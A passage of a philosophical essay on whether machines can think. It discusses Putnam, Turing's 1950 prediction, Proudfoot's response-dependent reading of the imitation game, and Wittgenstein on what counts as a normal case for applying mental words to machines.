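The objection that a machine either thinks or doesn't, whatever we decide, is partly a misunderstanding. When astronomers adopted a definition of "planet" in 2006 that excluded Pluto, they settled how to use a word for an object they could already describe in detail, and Pluto itself didn't change. Putnam can say that our decision would likewise leave Oscar unchanged, while giving the sentence "Oscar thinks" a truth value it had lacked.

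A more serious difficulty is that communities have often excluded beings who plainly did think. If a village refuses to treat strangers as people who can speak and reason, the strangers still think. Putnam can answer that the ordinary rules for "thinks" already cover all human beings, so the village has broken the rules rather than made a permissible decision. But then he needs to be sure that the rules don't already cover Oscar. His evidence is that every argument he examined, on either side, failed. That somewhat supports the idea that there is no answer, but someone may still produce a better argument.

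The objection is stronger for pain than for thought. If Oscar has burned his hand, it is hard to believe that whether it hurts depends on a decision we haven't made yet. It is easier to believe that "thinks" is vague, and that a machine could do much of what thinkers do while speakers still had some freedom to decide whether the word applied to it.

### How people come to speak

Turing predicted in 1950 that by the end of the century people would be able to speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted". Mays replied that if the question were only about the state of English in the year 2000, there would be no problem to discuss. People could come to talk this way because they had learned something about machines, changed the meaning of "think", or grown careless.

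Beran mentions Chomsky's comparison with flight. People once found it absurd to say that a man could fly, but it stopped seeming absurd as technology and the use of the word developed together. In such cases it may be impossible to say how much of the change was discovery and how much was a new use of a word. Nyiri cites Sherry Turkle's research from the 1980s, which found that older children who grew up with computers said that computers "think" but do not "feel". These children seem to have extended the word "think" to machines, but not "feel", without guidance from philosophers.

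Long accepts that constant contact with androids might lead us to enlarge our concept of mind. But he prefers to say that we would be using mental words in a secondary sense, as when a child says that her doll is in pain and gives it pretend aspirin. For example, some researchers in Utrecht defined "fear" in a robot as the belief that its current plan won't achieve its goal, which prompts it to try another. They didn't claim that the robot felt anything. The secondary sense works well for "fear" because the definition leaves out how fear feels. It is less clear what a similar definition of "infers" would leave out, so the two senses of that word may be hard to distinguish.

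### Proudfoot's reading of Turing

Turing may have thought that people's responses have a closer connection with thinking than this. In a 1948 report, he called intelligence an "emotional concept" and wrote that whether we regard something as intelligent depends as much on "our own state of mind and training" as on the thing itself. Proudfoot (2022), in *An Analysis of Turing's Criterion for 'Thinking'*, takes him to mean that intelligence is what philosophers now call a response-dependent concept. Some philosophers think colour concepts are like this, so that for a tomato to be red is for it to look red to normal viewers in normal light.

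On Proudfoot's reading, Turing's criterion is that a computer thinks if, in the actual world, it appears intelligent to an average interrogator in an imitation game that may cover any topic. This is only a sufficient condition, because Turing allowed that a thinking machine might fail the game. The restriction to the actual world excludes Block's look-up machine, which could exist only under other laws of nature. Proudfoot says her reading explains why Turing centred the game on an interrogator instead of simply setting the machine some problems.

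Proudfoot denies that this makes thinking a matter of opinion. Shlomo Danziger reads Turing as holding that a machine is intelligent if society comes to see it as intelligent, but Proudfoot points out that Turing thought it absurd to settle the question by a Gallup poll. Turing also expected that people who saw how a machine did something clever would refuse to call it thinking. Proudfoot adds that the design of his game guards against bias. Judges in early contests were so afraid of mistaking a machine for a person that they preferred to risk the opposite mistake.

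On this reading, learning that the woman's correspondent is a machine could not defeat the ascription of thought, because the criterion depends on how the correspondent appears to people who don't know what it is. But the same would be true of many other discoveries. If a tomato looks red to normal viewers in daylight, finding out which chemicals make it look red doesn't show that it isn't red. Similarly, a program that reliably appeared intelligent in the right conditions would think, even if we found out that it relied on a trick. Most people who found the trick would want to withdraw the judgement that the program thinks, which suggests that our concept of thought depends less on appearances than our concept of red does.

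Turing observed that we are less tempted to see intelligence in a thing once we can explain and predict what it does. So a machine may appear intelligent to a visitor and unintelligent to its engineer. Proudfoot gives priority to the visitor's response because Turing specified an average interrogator. A critic can also ask why ignorance of how a machine works should be the normal condition for judging it.

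### What is normal for a machine

The criterial view faces a similar question, because criteria hold only in normal cases. In remark 142 of the *Investigations*, Wittgenstein says that the use of a word is clearly laid down only for normal cases, and that the more abnormal a case is, the more doubtful it is what we should say. His example is pricing cheese by weight, which would lose its point if lumps of cheese often grew or shrank for no obvious reason. He says our ordinary ways of talking would likewise lose their point if exceptions became the rule, or if the two became about equally common.

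People learned from other people what is normal for thinkers. They know that someone who answers sensibly is not usually reading from a list, and that actors usually perform on stages. They have no such knowledge about a new kind of machine. Wittgenstein warns elsewhere against assuming that because we know what "It is five o'clock here" means, we also know what "It is five o'clock on the sun" means.

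A critic could say that the normal case is a living human being, which would make every machine abnormal and require the woman to withdraw her judgement as soon as she heard the news. But this only restates the claim that being a machine is an exception. It also excludes too much, since a visitor from another planet who learned English and wrote her sensible letters would be just as abnormal.

It doesn't help here to define a machine's normal condition as working as its designers intended, as an engineer might, because a look-up machine that always finds the right reply is working perfectly. That definition is useful for deciding whether a machine is broken.

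It seems more promising to ask what is usual among machines that converse, as we ask what is usual among people who groan, but we can't answer without an independent test for thought, which we lack. If most of these machines thought, sensible letters from a machine would normally be a sign of thought, and a conversing machine that didn't think would be the exception.

People can agree about some exceptions, though, such as a hidden clerk, a complete list of replies or a set of leaked questions. An investigator could open many machines and count how often she found something of that sort. If she found it in half of them, people would be wise to check any machine before saying that it thinks, and being a machine would be a reason for doubt, much as being on a stage is. If the investigator hardly ever found it, the woman would have no such reason to doubt a correspondent merely because it was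 a machine.

Even if machines turned out to be unreliable, people could still go by what other people say. Similarly, if only one dairy's cheese changed size, the shopkeeper could stop weighing that cheese and go on weighing the rest, as long as he could tell which was which. Telling the difference is becoming difficult with letters, because a person who receives a sensible letter from a stranger can no longer assume that a human wrote it. Inferring a human writer from a letter has therefore already lost some of its point, whether or not the machines that write letters think.
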